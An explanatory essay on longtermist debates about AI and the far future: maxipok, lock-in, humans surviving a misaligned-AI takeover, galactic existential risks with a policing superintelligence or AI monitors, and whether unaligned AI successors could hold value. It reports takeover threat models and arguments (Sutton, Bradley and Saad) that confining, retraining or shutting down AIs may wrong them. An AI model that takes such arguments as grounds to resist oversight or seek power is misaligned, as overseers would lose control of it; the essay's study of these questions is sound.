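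Evidence from human experience is mixed on whether feelings can become extremely intense. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the sensations of light, sound and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasant feelings do too. This suggests that extreme intensities are hard to reach.

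MacAskill and Assadi also ask whether you would prefer ten years as good as the best experiences of your life, or three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the ten years implicitly rates the best possible experience at less than 1,200 times the best that people have now. MacAskill and Assadi think the ten years are better, or at least not clearly worse. But we may be bad at imagining such experiences, and evolution had no reason to make our joys as strong as physics allows. They remain agnostic about this third argument.

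### Why the middle may not be empty

MacAskill and Assadi have two further arguments that apply even if valorium exists. One is that several groups may divide the universe between them. If only some of them make valorium, the future could have anywhere from almost none to all of its possible value, depending on how much of the universe those groups control. Giving people with better values a slightly larger share would then make the future slightly better, but such an improvement doesn't count under maxipok.

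This seems less convincing if the groups are very numerous. Suppose 10,000 of them control equal territories, and each independently has a 10% chance of using its territory well. The share of territory used well will nearly always be within a percentage point of 10%, so surviving futures would form a tight cluster. But Dichotomy also requires that we can't move the cluster, and raising each group's chance from 10% to 11% would move it, though this doesn't show that anyone could bring about such a change.

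Groups that want different things could also trade. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, which is much like Bostrom's compromise, the majority gets the Milky Way and a utilitarian minority gets every other galaxy, so both sides get nearly everything they want. They think such bargains are the most likely route to a mostly great future. Trade helps much less when two groups both want as much matter as possible for different purposes, such as worshipping rival gods. Threats could also do great harm. A group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort resources from a group that does. If suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out even a few threats could cancel much of the good elsewhere. MacAskill once estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. He has since raised this to between 5% and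 10%, partly because of the possibility of trade.

The other general argument is that we don't know which theory is right. If we average a two-cluster distribution with one that is spread out, the result has plenty of probability in the middle. MacAskill and Assadi admit that this is too simple, because the best futures might be so much better if Dichotomy is true that it should dominate our decisions even if it is unlikely. They reply that the same reasoning would favour a theory on which valorium is a hundred thousand times better than other things, then one on which it is ten billion times better, and so on without end. This is a good reason to distrust that reasoning, though it doesn't show that Dichotomy is false.

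In the forum discussion that followed, one critic defended a weaker dichotomy. On this view, *most* permanent changes that would predictably make the future worse would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. They would therefore be existential catastrophes, and preventing them would already be part of following maxipok. There would be exceptions, such as an even split of the galaxies between a good civilisation and a worthless one, but Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, so exceptions do not refute it. The critic adds that showing that a better action exists does not give people a reliable way to find it.

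I think this narrows the disagreement considerably. Preventing a permanent dictatorship, for example, could count as reducing existential risk or as improving the trajectory, depending on how bad the dictatorship would be. Maxipok also has a practical advantage, since rival governments can agree not to end the world more easily than they can agree on which values should govern it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) describes its own proposals as potential actions that nobody has deeply vetted. But the weaker dichotomy doesn't help with the world government, because a 5% loss is far from catastrophic and still outweighs the lives the government would be expected to save.

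### How advanced AI could make an outcome permanent

Another defence of maxipok is that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. Empires and moral codes come and go, so perhaps nothing milder will make any difference in a billion years. But MacAskill and Assadi point out that this argument would instead support maximising the chance that some civilisation originating with humans survives. A misaligned AI that killed everyone and settled the galaxies would count as such a civilisation, so preventing AI takeover would no longer be a priority.

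They also think lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. Lock-in is an event after which some values, institutions or division of power become effectively permanent. In the past, rulers died and their successors had different aims. An AI that enforced a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and reload the original version to check that its goals had not changed, so the constitution might last as long as the machines did.

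Even an AI that is copied exactly can change if it goes on learning. It will meet situations its designers never imagined, and may come to understand a word like "liberty" differently. Its behaviour could then drift even if the text of its constitution stayed the same. That would make the distant future less predictable, but wouldn't necessarily give anyone else a say in it.

Space settlement could also make an early advantage permanent. MacAskill and Assadi find it plausible that star systems are defence-dominant, meaning a group could hold one even against an attacker with far more resources. The attacker would have to strike across light years, while the defender could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy the system's resources before losing them. If so, the groups that first divide up the galaxies may keep their shares forever. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could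 soon get set in stone* adds less obvious possibilities, including the first immortal beings and people who permanently alter their own minds.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future (a measure of how widely its possible values are spread) will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from causes other than extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal judgement that would be hard to test.

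A few humans could seize power with an AI that was perfectly aligned with them. Today's dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to cooperate. Obedient AIs could do all those jobs and keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after his death. The corrigible assistants that Carlsmith hopes for would be well suited to this, unless their makers also gave them reasons to refuse.

The dictator wouldn't need such an AI at first. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, he secures power for ten years, uses that time to find a way to keep it for another twenty, and has advanced AI before those twenty years are over. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The future could then be decent or terrible, depending mostly on what one person wanted. Lock-in would also leave fewer parties to trade, and so less chance that any of them had good values.

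### Survival with almost nothing

Humanity could also survive a takeover by misaligned AIs but lose nearly all of the cosmic endowment. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, the forum writer Nesov argues that this is the most likely result if AI companies stay on their present course. He puts the chance of extinction at about 20%, and the chance that humanity gets a significant part of the endowment at about 2%. He assigns most of the remaining probability to permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but never control more than a small share of the endowment.

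Nesov argues that superintelligences might keep humanity alive because doing so would take very few of their resources and they might care about us a little. They would have no use for people, so they would have no reason to exploit us as farmers exploit animals. Training on human writing might leave them with about as much concern for us as we would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would save the octopuses from extinction if doing so were completely safe and took almost no resources.

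An AI that left us one star system would give up about one part in 10²² of what it could reach. It would lose more by delaying its expansion to keep us alive. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month. At Ord's figure of three galaxies lost per year, a month's delay would lose a quarter of a galaxy, or about one part in 70 billion of what the AI could reach. The AI might give up even less by scanning people's brains and running them as digital minds.

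A tiny fraction of the universe is still a lot of matter, though, and whether an AI would give it up depends on the form its concern takes. One of Redwood's readers gives a made-up example in which each human death counts as −1 for the AI and each star it uses as +1,000. This AI would leave us the Solar System, because it would lose 8 billion points by killing everyone and gain only 1,000 by using the Sun. But a month's delay would lose it over 10¹¹ stars, or more than 10¹⁴ points, and it would kill everyone to avoid that. An AI that reserved a billionth of its resources for human welfare could just as fairly be said to care about us slightly, but it could easily accept the delay.

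Redwood Research estimates about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. It thinks this motive would be too weak to save them about a fifth of the time, for example because the AIs were impatient or racing one another. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to kill people, it estimates that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. The reader with the made-up numbers sees at most a 10–15% chance that the AIs would care about humans even a little. He thinks that training good enough to produce real concern for humans would probably have prevented the takeover too.

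One of Nesov's readers compares the sunlight Earth needs to a couple of dollars of a billionaire's fortune, and notes that billionaires don't give you a couple of dollars. Nesov replies that there are too many small causes for a billionaire to fund them all, whereas there is only one humanity and it would be hard to overlook. But he agrees that needing so little sunlight only helps humanity if the AI wants to spare it.

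How much such a rescue would save depends again on whether value has a ceiling. If value grows in proportion to resources, one star system out of 10²² is worth almost nothing compared with what humanity could have had. If a hundred billion happy people would bring value close to the ceiling, they might fit around a single star, and the loss could be small as long as the AIs did nothing terrible with the other star systems.

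## The case that the danger continues after a galaxy is settled

Jordan Stone's essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) argues that some dangers grow as a civilisation spreads, even if it has kept control of its AIs and chosen good values. Settling the Milky Way would protect it from being ended by an asteroid or a war on one planet, since the other planets would survive. But if any one settlement can start something that destroys all the others, each new settlement adds a place where it could start. Given enough settlements and time, Stone argues, somebody will start it, by accident or on purpose. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog later named this the vulnerable universe hypothesis. Stone, who wrote the essay as a PhD student, has since explained that "probably" in the title means a little over 50%.

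*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) discusses an older argument against settling space, made by the philosopher Torres, who expected war between settlements to be so catastrophic that each second of delay is immensely desirable. Bostrom had counted each second of delay as a loss. Stone's argument needs only one settlement among a great many to make a mistake, whereas Torres has to show that distant settlements would have reasons to fight. Ord, commenting on Stone's essay, thinks this difference makes Stone's argument more robust and easier to analyse.

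### Which dangers a civilisation can outgrow

Supervolcanoes, asteroid impacts, nuclear war and a runaway greenhouse effect could each ruin Earth, but a self-sufficient colony on another planet would survive them. A supernova reaches further and can irradiate neighbouring star systems, and a quasar at the centre of a galaxy could strip the atmospheres from planets across much of its inner region. These dangers also have a limited range, so a civilisation that spread widely enough would survive them.

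Stone is mainly interested in galactic existential risks, which are events that could destroy the long-term potential of a spacefaring civilisation however far it had spread. Most of his examples spread by themselves. Someone might build self-replicating probes that hunt down inhabited planets. Strange matter, which is hypothetical, might convert ordinary matter into more strange matter on contact. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical transition of space to a lower-energy state, would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A hostile superintelligence or alien civilisation could use any of these as a weapon.

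Stone puts numbers on ten such dangers and says that they can only be guesses. Five of them are:

| Danger | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it could end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |

Stone concludes that his list is extremely likely to include at least one real threat. If the five guesses were independent, the chance that at least one danger was both possible and deadly would be over 99%. But the top three rows all depend largely on whether attack beats defence once technology is advanced enough. If defence wins, those three dangers mostly disappear, and the other two leave a chance of 58%. In a sequel of February 2026, Stone leans towards defence winning. He now puts the chance that galactic existential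 risks are real at anywhere from 20% to 70%, "depending on the day". Superintelligence is no longer listed separately among the four dangers that worry him most, and appears only as something a hostile probe might carry.

The original essay included superintelligence because alignment might have to succeed again wherever someone could build a new one. Even if humanity's first superintelligence is aligned, settlers thousands of light years away could later build another and get its goals wrong. Stone thought this second AI could defeat even an older and larger rival, because destroying things is easier than protecting them. It would be especially dangerous if its goals didn't require it to survive. An AI built to end suffering regardless of the consequences might be like this, and Stone thinks a wish to end suffering is the most likely reason for anyone to destroy a galaxy.

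*Space settlement and the time of perils* points out that a misaligned AI or a pernicious ideology can travel as information, at the speed of light, to settlements that no physical attack could harm. It quotes Ord's claim in *The Precipice* that the risks of disease, war and tyranny are somewhat correlated between planets, while those of unaligned AI and vacuum collapse are almost completely correlated. On this view, settling a second planet gives almost no protection against a superintelligence, although it is a good backup against an asteroid.

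There may also be dangers that nobody has thought of. Stone listed 100 threats to Earth from space and plotted them by decade of discovery, as a rough guide to how quickly people find new ones. The rate seems to have peaked, but he still assumes he has named fewer than half of the galactic risks. This assumption is another guess, because a list of threats to Earth is weak evidence about what a far more advanced civilisation might find.

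### How many settlements are safest?

A small model in Ord's comment shows how settlement can first lower the risk and then raise it. A civilisation lives on n planets. In each century, each planet has a 10% chance of destroying only itself and a one in a million chance of destroying everything. If at least one planet survives, its people resettle the others before the next century. The civilisation ends only if all n planets destroy themselves in the same century or if one planet destroys everything.

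Write p for the local risk of 0.1 and q for the shared risk of 0.000001. If all these events are independent, the risk per century is

R(n) = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)(1 − q)ⁿ,

which is very close to pⁿ + nq, or 0.1ⁿ + n/1,000,000, as long as both terms are small. The first term shrinks tenfold with every planet added. The second grows by one in a million each time.

| Planets | Chance that all destroy themselves | Chance that one destroys everything | Total risk per century |
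|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 in a million | about 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2 in a million | about 1% |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 6 in a million | 7 in a million |
| 7 | 0.1 in a million | 7 in a million | 7.1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 63% | 63% |

The risk is lowest at six planets. A seventh would remove 0.9 in a million of the local risk and add 1 in a million of the shared risk, so the total would rise slightly. For a million planets, adding the two terms would give 100%. The true figure is 63% because in some centuries two or more planets would start a catastrophe and in others none would.

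Making each planet safer greatly helps a large civilisation but hardly changes the safest number of planets. If the shared risk per planet were one in a trillion instead of one in a million, that number would rise only from six to twelve. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If 100 billion of them each had a settlement, the shared risk per settlement would have to be about one in ten trillion to keep the total risk at 1% per century. Ord doubts that anyone could achieve this. He adds that the actual probability must be that low, but people don't need to be certain to that degree that it is.

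Ord calls the model overly simple and its numbers arbitrary. The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that settlements fail independently, which enters the calculation in two places. The first term assumes that planets destroy themselves for unrelated reasons. If there were a 1% chance each century of a disaster that struck every planet, such as a flaw in software they all used, adding more planets could not bring the risk below 1%. The model would then make small-scale settlement look safer than it was.

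The second term assumes that each new planet brings a fresh chance of destroying everything. That seems reasonable if every planet has its own government, scientists and machines. But suppose the same AI system ran a million planets by the same rules. If it would never permit a dangerous experiment, a million copies of it would be as safe as one. The planets would share one large uncertainty about whether the system was sound, and the risk would not grow in proportion to their number. Ord similarly suspects that doubling the number of people in a well-governed star system would not double the risk, while doubling the number of independently governed star systems might.

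Uncertainty about physics also limits how far the risk can add up. If there is a 50% chance that nothing could destroy a whole galaxy, the chance of such a catastrophe cannot exceed 50%, however many settlements there are and however long they last. Stone's claim that a catastrophe is practically certain applies only if such dangers are real, as he says. Each century of survival would be some evidence that they aren't.

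Even a small constant risk matters because the future is so long. At the safest number of planets, a risk of 7 in a million per century gives a civilisation an expected lifetime of about 14 million years and almost no chance of lasting a billion. To have a real chance of surviving indefinitely, it would have to keep reducing its risk. If the risk started at 1% per century and fell by a tenth every century, the total risk over all time would be only about 10%. If it stayed at 1%, the civilisation would have even odds of ending within 7,000 years.

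Local disasters are easier to deal with. If planets failed independently and could never harm one another, Ord says, a civilisation would have a real chance of lasting forever even if its number of planets grew only with the logarithm of time. In his example, it would add two planets for each tenfold increase in its age. Adding planets doesn't work against the shared risk, because each backup can also be the source of the disaster.

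### Three ways to remove the danger

In his sequel, Stone argues that the danger depends on three conditions. The actors in space, whether civilisations or individual AIs, must be powerful enough to start a galactic catastrophe. They must be divergent, meaning that they make decisions independently and may come to want different things. They must also be abundant, so that there are many chances for something to go wrong. Removing any one condition would greatly reduce the risk, but would also mean giving up some freedom or some of the cosmic endowment.

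A civilisation could limit power by capping the resources anyone may own. Suppose that triggering vacuum decay, if that is possible, took the energy of 100 stars. A law could then forbid anyone to control more than 50. An enforcer with far more than 50 stars would punish anyone who broke the law, and could use its stars for something worthwhile in the meantime. But two groups with 50 stars each could pool them, so the enforcer would have to watch who cooperated with whom. Stone worries that this leaves little room for free will. The enforcer could also become corrupt, change its values or cause the catastrophe itself. Settlements could instead agree to act together against anyone who exceeded the cap, but among billions of settlements, some would probably decide that the cap was foolish. A cap also would not prevent dangers that take little energy to start, such as a probe that copies itself.

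To reduce divergence among settlements, every expedition could carry the same AI system, which would receive updates from a central authority about newly discovered dangers or better moral theories. The settlements would then lose much of their freedom to experiment with different ways of living. They would also share the same weaknesses, so one computer virus or bad update could cripple them all. Stone thinks the safest civilisation would probably have enough independent settlements to survive local disasters but few enough to coordinate.

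Settlements might also become more alike without anyone forcing them to. If advanced civilisations tend to discover the same moral truths, they may all decide not to risk destroying the galaxy, and Stone considers this one of the best reasons not to be alarmed. MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts about moral convergence matter less here, because people who disagree about what is ultimately good can still agree that the galaxy should continue. But nearly everyone would have to agree, because if even one settlement in a million came to think that existence does more harm than good, a galaxy with 100 billion settlements would contain 100,000 of them.

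A civilisation could also keep the number of actors small. The simplest way is to stay at home, but that gives up nearly all of the cosmic endowment. The civilisation would give up less if it sent out machines that collect matter and energy but have no goals or governments of their own. If the machines had to bring everything back, they could use at most an eighth of the reachable volume, because nothing can return from more than halfway to its edge. They could instead use the resources where they found them, for example to run happy digital minds.

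Ord suggests several kinds of settlement that would be too weak to threaten anyone else. People could live in pleasant low-tech societies, or in virtual worlds, maintained by machines, from which they could not affect the outside world. Virtual worlds would preserve most of the cosmic endowment if digital minds can be conscious, and people inside them might have more freedom than anyone has today. But they would have no control over the machines they lived on, and would permanently depend on whoever designed those machines.

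Stone doesn't choose among these plans, partly because he doesn't want to help lock in a goal for everyone else. He expects that an aligned superintelligence would replace any plan people make now. The plans assume that humanity is alone. If other civilisations exist, humanity can't keep the number of actors small by restraining itself, and a cautious civilisation might have little influence on those that spread faster.

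### A superintelligence that polices the galaxy

Any remedy would need enforcement across enormous distances. Ord has long thought that humanity should bind its settlements to a common constitution that forbids attacks, preparations for advanced weapons and improper seizures of territory. He had not noticed until he read Stone that peaceful settlements could still multiply the risk of accidents. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* suggests a treaty with other advanced civilisations against experiments that could endanger everyone. But a settlement that ignored the treaty or constitution could finish its experiment before anyone nearby could react.

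Stone's first essay therefore proposes that an aligned superintelligence police the galaxy. Because messages take so long to travel between stars, it would probably consist of many AIs that act separately but follow the same policy. This system would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers, and be impossible to overthrow, deceive or avoid. It would need to know every way a galactic catastrophe could happen, observe anyone who began to bring one about, and have the power to stop them. It would also have to find any new alien civilisation and protect it in the same way. Stone remarks that such an all-knowing and all-powerful protector more or less fits the description of God.

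The properties that would make such a system effective would also make its mistakes permanent. If it were slightly wrong about which activities were dangerous, it might forbid harmless research everywhere and forever. If a small group designed it to serve themselves, nobody could remove them. Stone admits that the proposal has "very authoritarian vibes", and hopes that a long period of reflection before expansion would reveal either a better alternative or a way to protect freedom.

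Stone regards a galaxy locked into vast suffering with no way out as the worst possible outcome, worse than destruction. This could happen if the police prevented anyone from destroying the galaxy but allowed some settlements to torture the minds they create, or if the police themselves imposed a miserable way of life. His system would therefore have to prevent large-scale suffering as well as catastrophe. Preventing such suffering would also remove what he considers the most likely motive for destroying a galaxy. As a last resort, he suggests that the designers might leave a back door that would let someone end the civilisation if the system failed. But the back door would itself be a galactic existential risk, and someone might use it when the situation was not hopeless.

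One reader proposed a much narrower system. Machines in every settlement would check only whether anyone was preparing something that could destroy the galaxy, and would immediately delete everything else they saw. They would raise an alarm but could not act on it. Stone thinks this could work against projects that take a long time to build, because the alarm would go out well before the equipment was ready. It would fail against anything quick. If a settlement's nearest neighbour were five light years away, help would take at least ten years to arrive after the alarm, so someone on the spot would need the power to intervene.

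The proposals also differ in how soon they would have to be in place. *Destroying the universe*, an independent essay about vacuum decay, finds it very unlikely that anyone could trigger the decay with the resources of Earth or the Solar System. It still concludes that letting everyone colonise space as they please would be inadvisable if a sufficiently advanced civilisation could trigger it. On that view, the danger would come later, if at all, from the first settlers' descendants.

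### Would advanced AI solve the problem first?

Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who commented on the essay, thinks interstellar travel will probably not doom the future. Colonising other stars is slow and difficult, so he expects very capable AIs to exist first and to have plenty of time to find solutions, provided humanity solves alignment. If settlement would lead to disaster, people and their AIs would probably notice and act. For example, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research suggests that AI monitors could travel with the settlers and stop them from breaking the law.

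A monitor in each settlement avoids the delay that would defeat a distant police force. Ord's calculation also depends on the settlements' risks being independent, which they would not be if every settlement had the same reliable monitor. However, the monitors would have to remain reliable for billions of years while settlers had every opportunity to study them, and any error in the shared design would be present in every settlement. Shlegeris's proposal shows that the risk need not grow with each settlement, but how low it would be depends on how well people can align the monitors.

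A reader of the essay on the forum LessWrong went further, arguing that by the time an interstellar civilisation exists, a superintelligence would almost certainly have reached technological maturity and would govern all settled matter. Nobody inside the civilisation could then start a catastrophe, on this view. Stone replied that the important moment comes earlier, when an interstellar civilisation becomes inevitable. That might be the launch of the first mission whose descendants will keep spreading. AI that greatly speeds up technological progress could make such a launch possible before there is a superintelligence to govern it.

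A premature launch would probably be reversible. Stone says that an early ship would be slow, that its passengers would not rush to settle a second star, and that later ships could overtake them. But the settlers might refuse to accept an AI government, and forcing them to accept it would be a poor start for a system meant to keep the peace. Stone would prefer that nobody travel to other stars until there is a solution. When he wrote, the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, put the first interstellar mission with people on board in 2248. If that is roughly right, there are more than two centuries in which advanced AI could arrive first. Stone's sequel comes closer to his critics' position by recommending work on AI alignment as the most practical response to the whole problem.

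### How the problem differs from misalignment on Earth

A misaligned superintelligence could end humanity's prospects before anyone had left the Solar System. Galactic risks become a separate problem only once settlements can act on their own, and they last as long as those settlements do. It may still be best to prevent them early, because a rule is much easier to apply to one ship than to a billion star systems later settled from it.

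Coordinating to prevent a catastrophe could be harder in a settled galaxy than on Earth. Only a few companies and governments could build the first superintelligence, and they could in principle inspect one another's work, but a settled galaxy might have billions of independent actors, most of whom would never meet. A laboratory on Earth that discovered a dangerous flaw could warn all the others within seconds, while a warning sent across the Milky Way could take 100,000 years to arrive. If the danger were vacuum decay, which would spread at nearly the speed of light, the warning would arrive only just before the decay did.

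On Earth, aligning the first superintelligence might be enough if it had a decisive lead, because it could then stop anyone from building a misaligned one. In a settled galaxy, people would have to solve alignment again everywhere a new superintelligence could be built, unless the first one or its copies got there before them. An aligned superintelligence that led the expansion could therefore prevent misaligned ones both on Earth and across the galaxy, but it would have to stay aligned while billions of its copies worked too far apart to correct one another in time.

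## The case that AI successors could realise the value themselves

How much value would be lost in a takeover by misaligned AIs depends on what the AIs did with the galaxies afterwards. Calling this a near-total loss assumes that they would create almost nothing of value. Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt this, for several reasons. AIs might be conscious and live well, in which case their lives would have value whatever they were working on. They might set out to do good, because they learned from people or because careful thought leads capable minds to similar conclusions about what is good. Or humanity's descendants might use the galaxies so poorly that AIs would do no worse.

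### Proud parents and automated corporations

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does well), is among the most optimistic. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AIs or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us. He argued that no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity about how to run the world, and that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level. Over time, he said, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

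Sutton thinks we should be proud of the arrival of designed minds, which he ranks among the great stages of the universe, alongside the formation of stars and planets and the origin of life. He thinks we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring or as horrifying strangers. In a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he again called AI the inevitable next step, which he wants people to embrace "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

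Patel objected that the Nazis were human too, and nobody would hand them the future out of kinship. Sutton answered that humanity's record is far from perfect, and that it is rather aggressive to insist that the future go the way you want. But he also said that change should be voluntary, and a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence would not be. His four-step argument shows at most that AIs will end up with power, not which AIs, and he grants that some possible outcomes are bad.

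Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in a 2018 essay when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He calls an AI unaligned if it isn't trying to do what its operators want, whether or not they would regret the result. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* discusses his distinction between an AI that deserves moral concern and a good successor, which is an AI we should be happy to see in charge. An AI that can suffer deserves moral concern, but it might still do terrible things if it controlled a galaxy.

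Christiano thought that people who would welcome any AI descendants were picturing them as children, and that comparing AIs to corporations was just as accurate. His example, which the researcher Matthew Barnett quotes in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), is an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe doing some strange equivalent of maximising profit.

Christiano's example of a possible good successor is deliberately far-fetched. In it, developers simulate Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show its members the real world and give them control of it. These people never agreed to serve us, but their position is much like ours, and the golden rule suggests treating them as we would want our own simulators to treat us. One of his readers objected that the plan still depends on the simulated people having decent values.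 Christiano would much rather build an aligned AI, because people could then take their time choosing a successor.

### Would AIs have lives worth living?

Barnett starts from utilitarianism, which gives no reason to favour human preferences as such. Aligning AIs changes what they want, but they will probably get what they want either way, so alignment adds no value by itself. It would add value if misaligned AIs were less likely to be conscious, or less likely to create other conscious beings. Barnett finds only weak reasons to expect either.

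He points out that an AI that wanted only paperclips could still enjoy making them. A person's wish for a luxury watch is hardly nobler, but fulfilling it can bring satisfaction. He also doubts that consciousness is rare. Many people think octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm more than 530 million years ago. If evolution produced consciousness at least twice, it may arise in any sufficiently sophisticated mind. Some leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and AIs could process information in the same way.

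Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would not need consciousness. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue would not have played better if it had felt pleasure and pain. Even an AI that began with experiences might remove them if they served none of its goals. Octopuses, if they are conscious, are limited evidence against this guess, because they and humans both evolved with nerve cells and neither could redesign their own minds. Deep Blue is also limited evidence, since all it did was play chess.

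Conscious AIs would also have to be numerous and live well. An AI that wanted paperclips would have reason to turn most matter into paperclips and run only as many minds as the work required. Barnett notes that consciousness may not matter to preference utilitarians, who value the satisfaction of preferences. They would still have to decide how much one AI's satisfied preference counts. If a single mind fills a billion galaxies with paperclips, it isn't obvious that this is a billion times as good as filling one.

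One commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* doubts that economic production will be the main source of future beings. Beings created deliberately to have good lives could hold far more value than workers who happen to be conscious. Suppose a galaxy devoted to good lives is worth 1,000 units and one devoted to production is worth 1. If humanity devotes 1% of its galaxies to good lives and the rest to production, its galaxies are worth about 11 units each on average. If AIs devote none of theirs to good lives, their galaxies are worth 1 unit each, or 9% as much. If they devote half a percent, the average rises to about 6. On these made-up numbers, the value of a future run by AIs depends much more on what the AIs want than on whether their workers are conscious.

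### Would AIs want good things?

Like Carlsmith and Pope, Barnett expects training on human writing to give AIs many human ideas about what is valuable. He admits that an AI could learn these ideas without acquiring the preferences that go with them, but he sees little reason to expect anything as perverse as a desire for paperclips.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow that training might give an AI something like happiness and a preference for having lots of it. To matter for the far future, that preference would also have to survive until the AI became a superintelligence and still be strong enough to affect what it did. If each of these three things had a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be about a third.

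Häggström argues that an AI would have reason to protect whatever final goals it had. This would help good goals survive as well as bad ones. A jumble of half-formed preferences would be less secure, because the AI might discard some of them as it sorted them out. Sutton describes another way values could change. A future AI might send copies of itself to learn about distant places, then merge what they had learned into its own mind. This material could contain viruses or hidden goals, and he warns that "you can lose your mind this way".

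Reflection might also lead all capable minds to the same values. Häggström pictures every possible goal as a point in a space, and an AI's goal moves through that space as the AI reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the goal could settle at almost any point. If morality is objective and any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey it, the goal could settle at only one. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with the insight behind an intermediate possibility, in which there are a few settling points and each attracts the goals around it. Developers would then only have to start the AI with a goal that leads to the right one.

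The version with one resting point requires that moral realism is true, meaning that there are objective moral truths, and that knowing those truths would make the AI act on them. Häggström calls the full set of requirements the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out.

An essay in Forethought's newsletter recommends handing over to AIs that philosophise carefully and act on their conclusions, even where those differ greatly from current human practice. AIs that merely mirrored human values would preserve our moral mistakes. This argument supports a planned handover, but it gives little reason to be reassured about a misaligned AI, which might not try to find out what is right.

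Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that the cosmos may already contain powerful beings, such as very old civilisations, whose preferences or agreements amount to norms. He calls these beings the cosmic host. If they exist, we may have both moral and self-interested reasons to build a superintelligence that respects their norms, and it might be arrogant to insist that our own values prevail at all costs. He doesn't endorse building just any AI, since one that turned everything it reached into titanium cubes would presumably be very bad for its neighbours. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea relies on poorly supported assumptions about what aliens and advanced AIs want and whether such different minds would think alike. It is also unclear how we could learn the norms of a host we have never observed.

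### What moral realism would leave unsettled

If the Tall Order were true, a superintelligence would do what is objectively right, but this might not include keeping us alive. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and suffering. The AI would then convert all the matter it could reach into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so it would convert our matter too. Humanity would be extinct, but nothing would have gone wrong by the true standard of value.

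If hedonistic utilitarianism is true but knowing this doesn't force an AI to act on it, people who could choose the AI's values would have to decide between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe. Häggström discusses Bostrom's compromise, which would preserve the Milky Way for people and animals and turn the rest of the universe into hedonium.

By Ord's count, the preserve would take one galaxy in 20 billion from the hedonists. But Bostrom's estimate implies that the Milky Way's 100 billion stars could support about 10³⁶ simulated minds at once, so an AI that strictly maximised pleasure would refuse the compromise, however small the fraction. The compromise is therefore available only if people can set the AI's values, or at least have enough power to bargain.

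People who reject hedonism might also dislike the compromise. If what matters is a rich and varied civilisation, and twice as many galaxies can hold twice as much of it, the compromise gives away nearly all of the value. It suits people who are unsure whether hedonism is true and think one galaxy has room for most of what humanity could want.

### Would people do any better?

Barnett's other main argument is that people are not very utilitarian, and few want to fill the universe with happy beings. Apart from having children, people most often bring conscious creatures into existence to use them, as farmers do when they raise animals for meat. Many people also want to leave nature alone, even though wild animals suffer and the land could support other minds. With aligned AI, Barnett expects people to spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families. Whether the AIs serving them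 were conscious would then depend on whether conscious or unconscious workers were cheaper, much as it would in a future run by misaligned AIs.

People might also treat AI workers badly. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AIs whose interests matter morally, it will be extremely hard to keep control of them without mistreating them. Confining a system, rewriting its preferences and switching it off are natural safety measures, but they could seriously wrong a system that has interests of its own. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, question whether AI should be aligned with human preferences, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists.

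Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that good things will exist in the distant future mainly because somebody wants them to. Human descendants would presumably choose a future with conscious beings who care about one another and are happy about real events in their lives. Some people today also want to create as much wellbeing as they can, but nobody knows whether any misaligned AI would. If MacAskill is right about trade, a small minority who wanted this might be able to get most of the galaxies.

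This seems a good reason to expect more from people than from an AI whose goals came about by accident. But it doesn't show that people would do well, and MacAskill himself expects that if humanity survives, the future will achieve only a small part of what it could.

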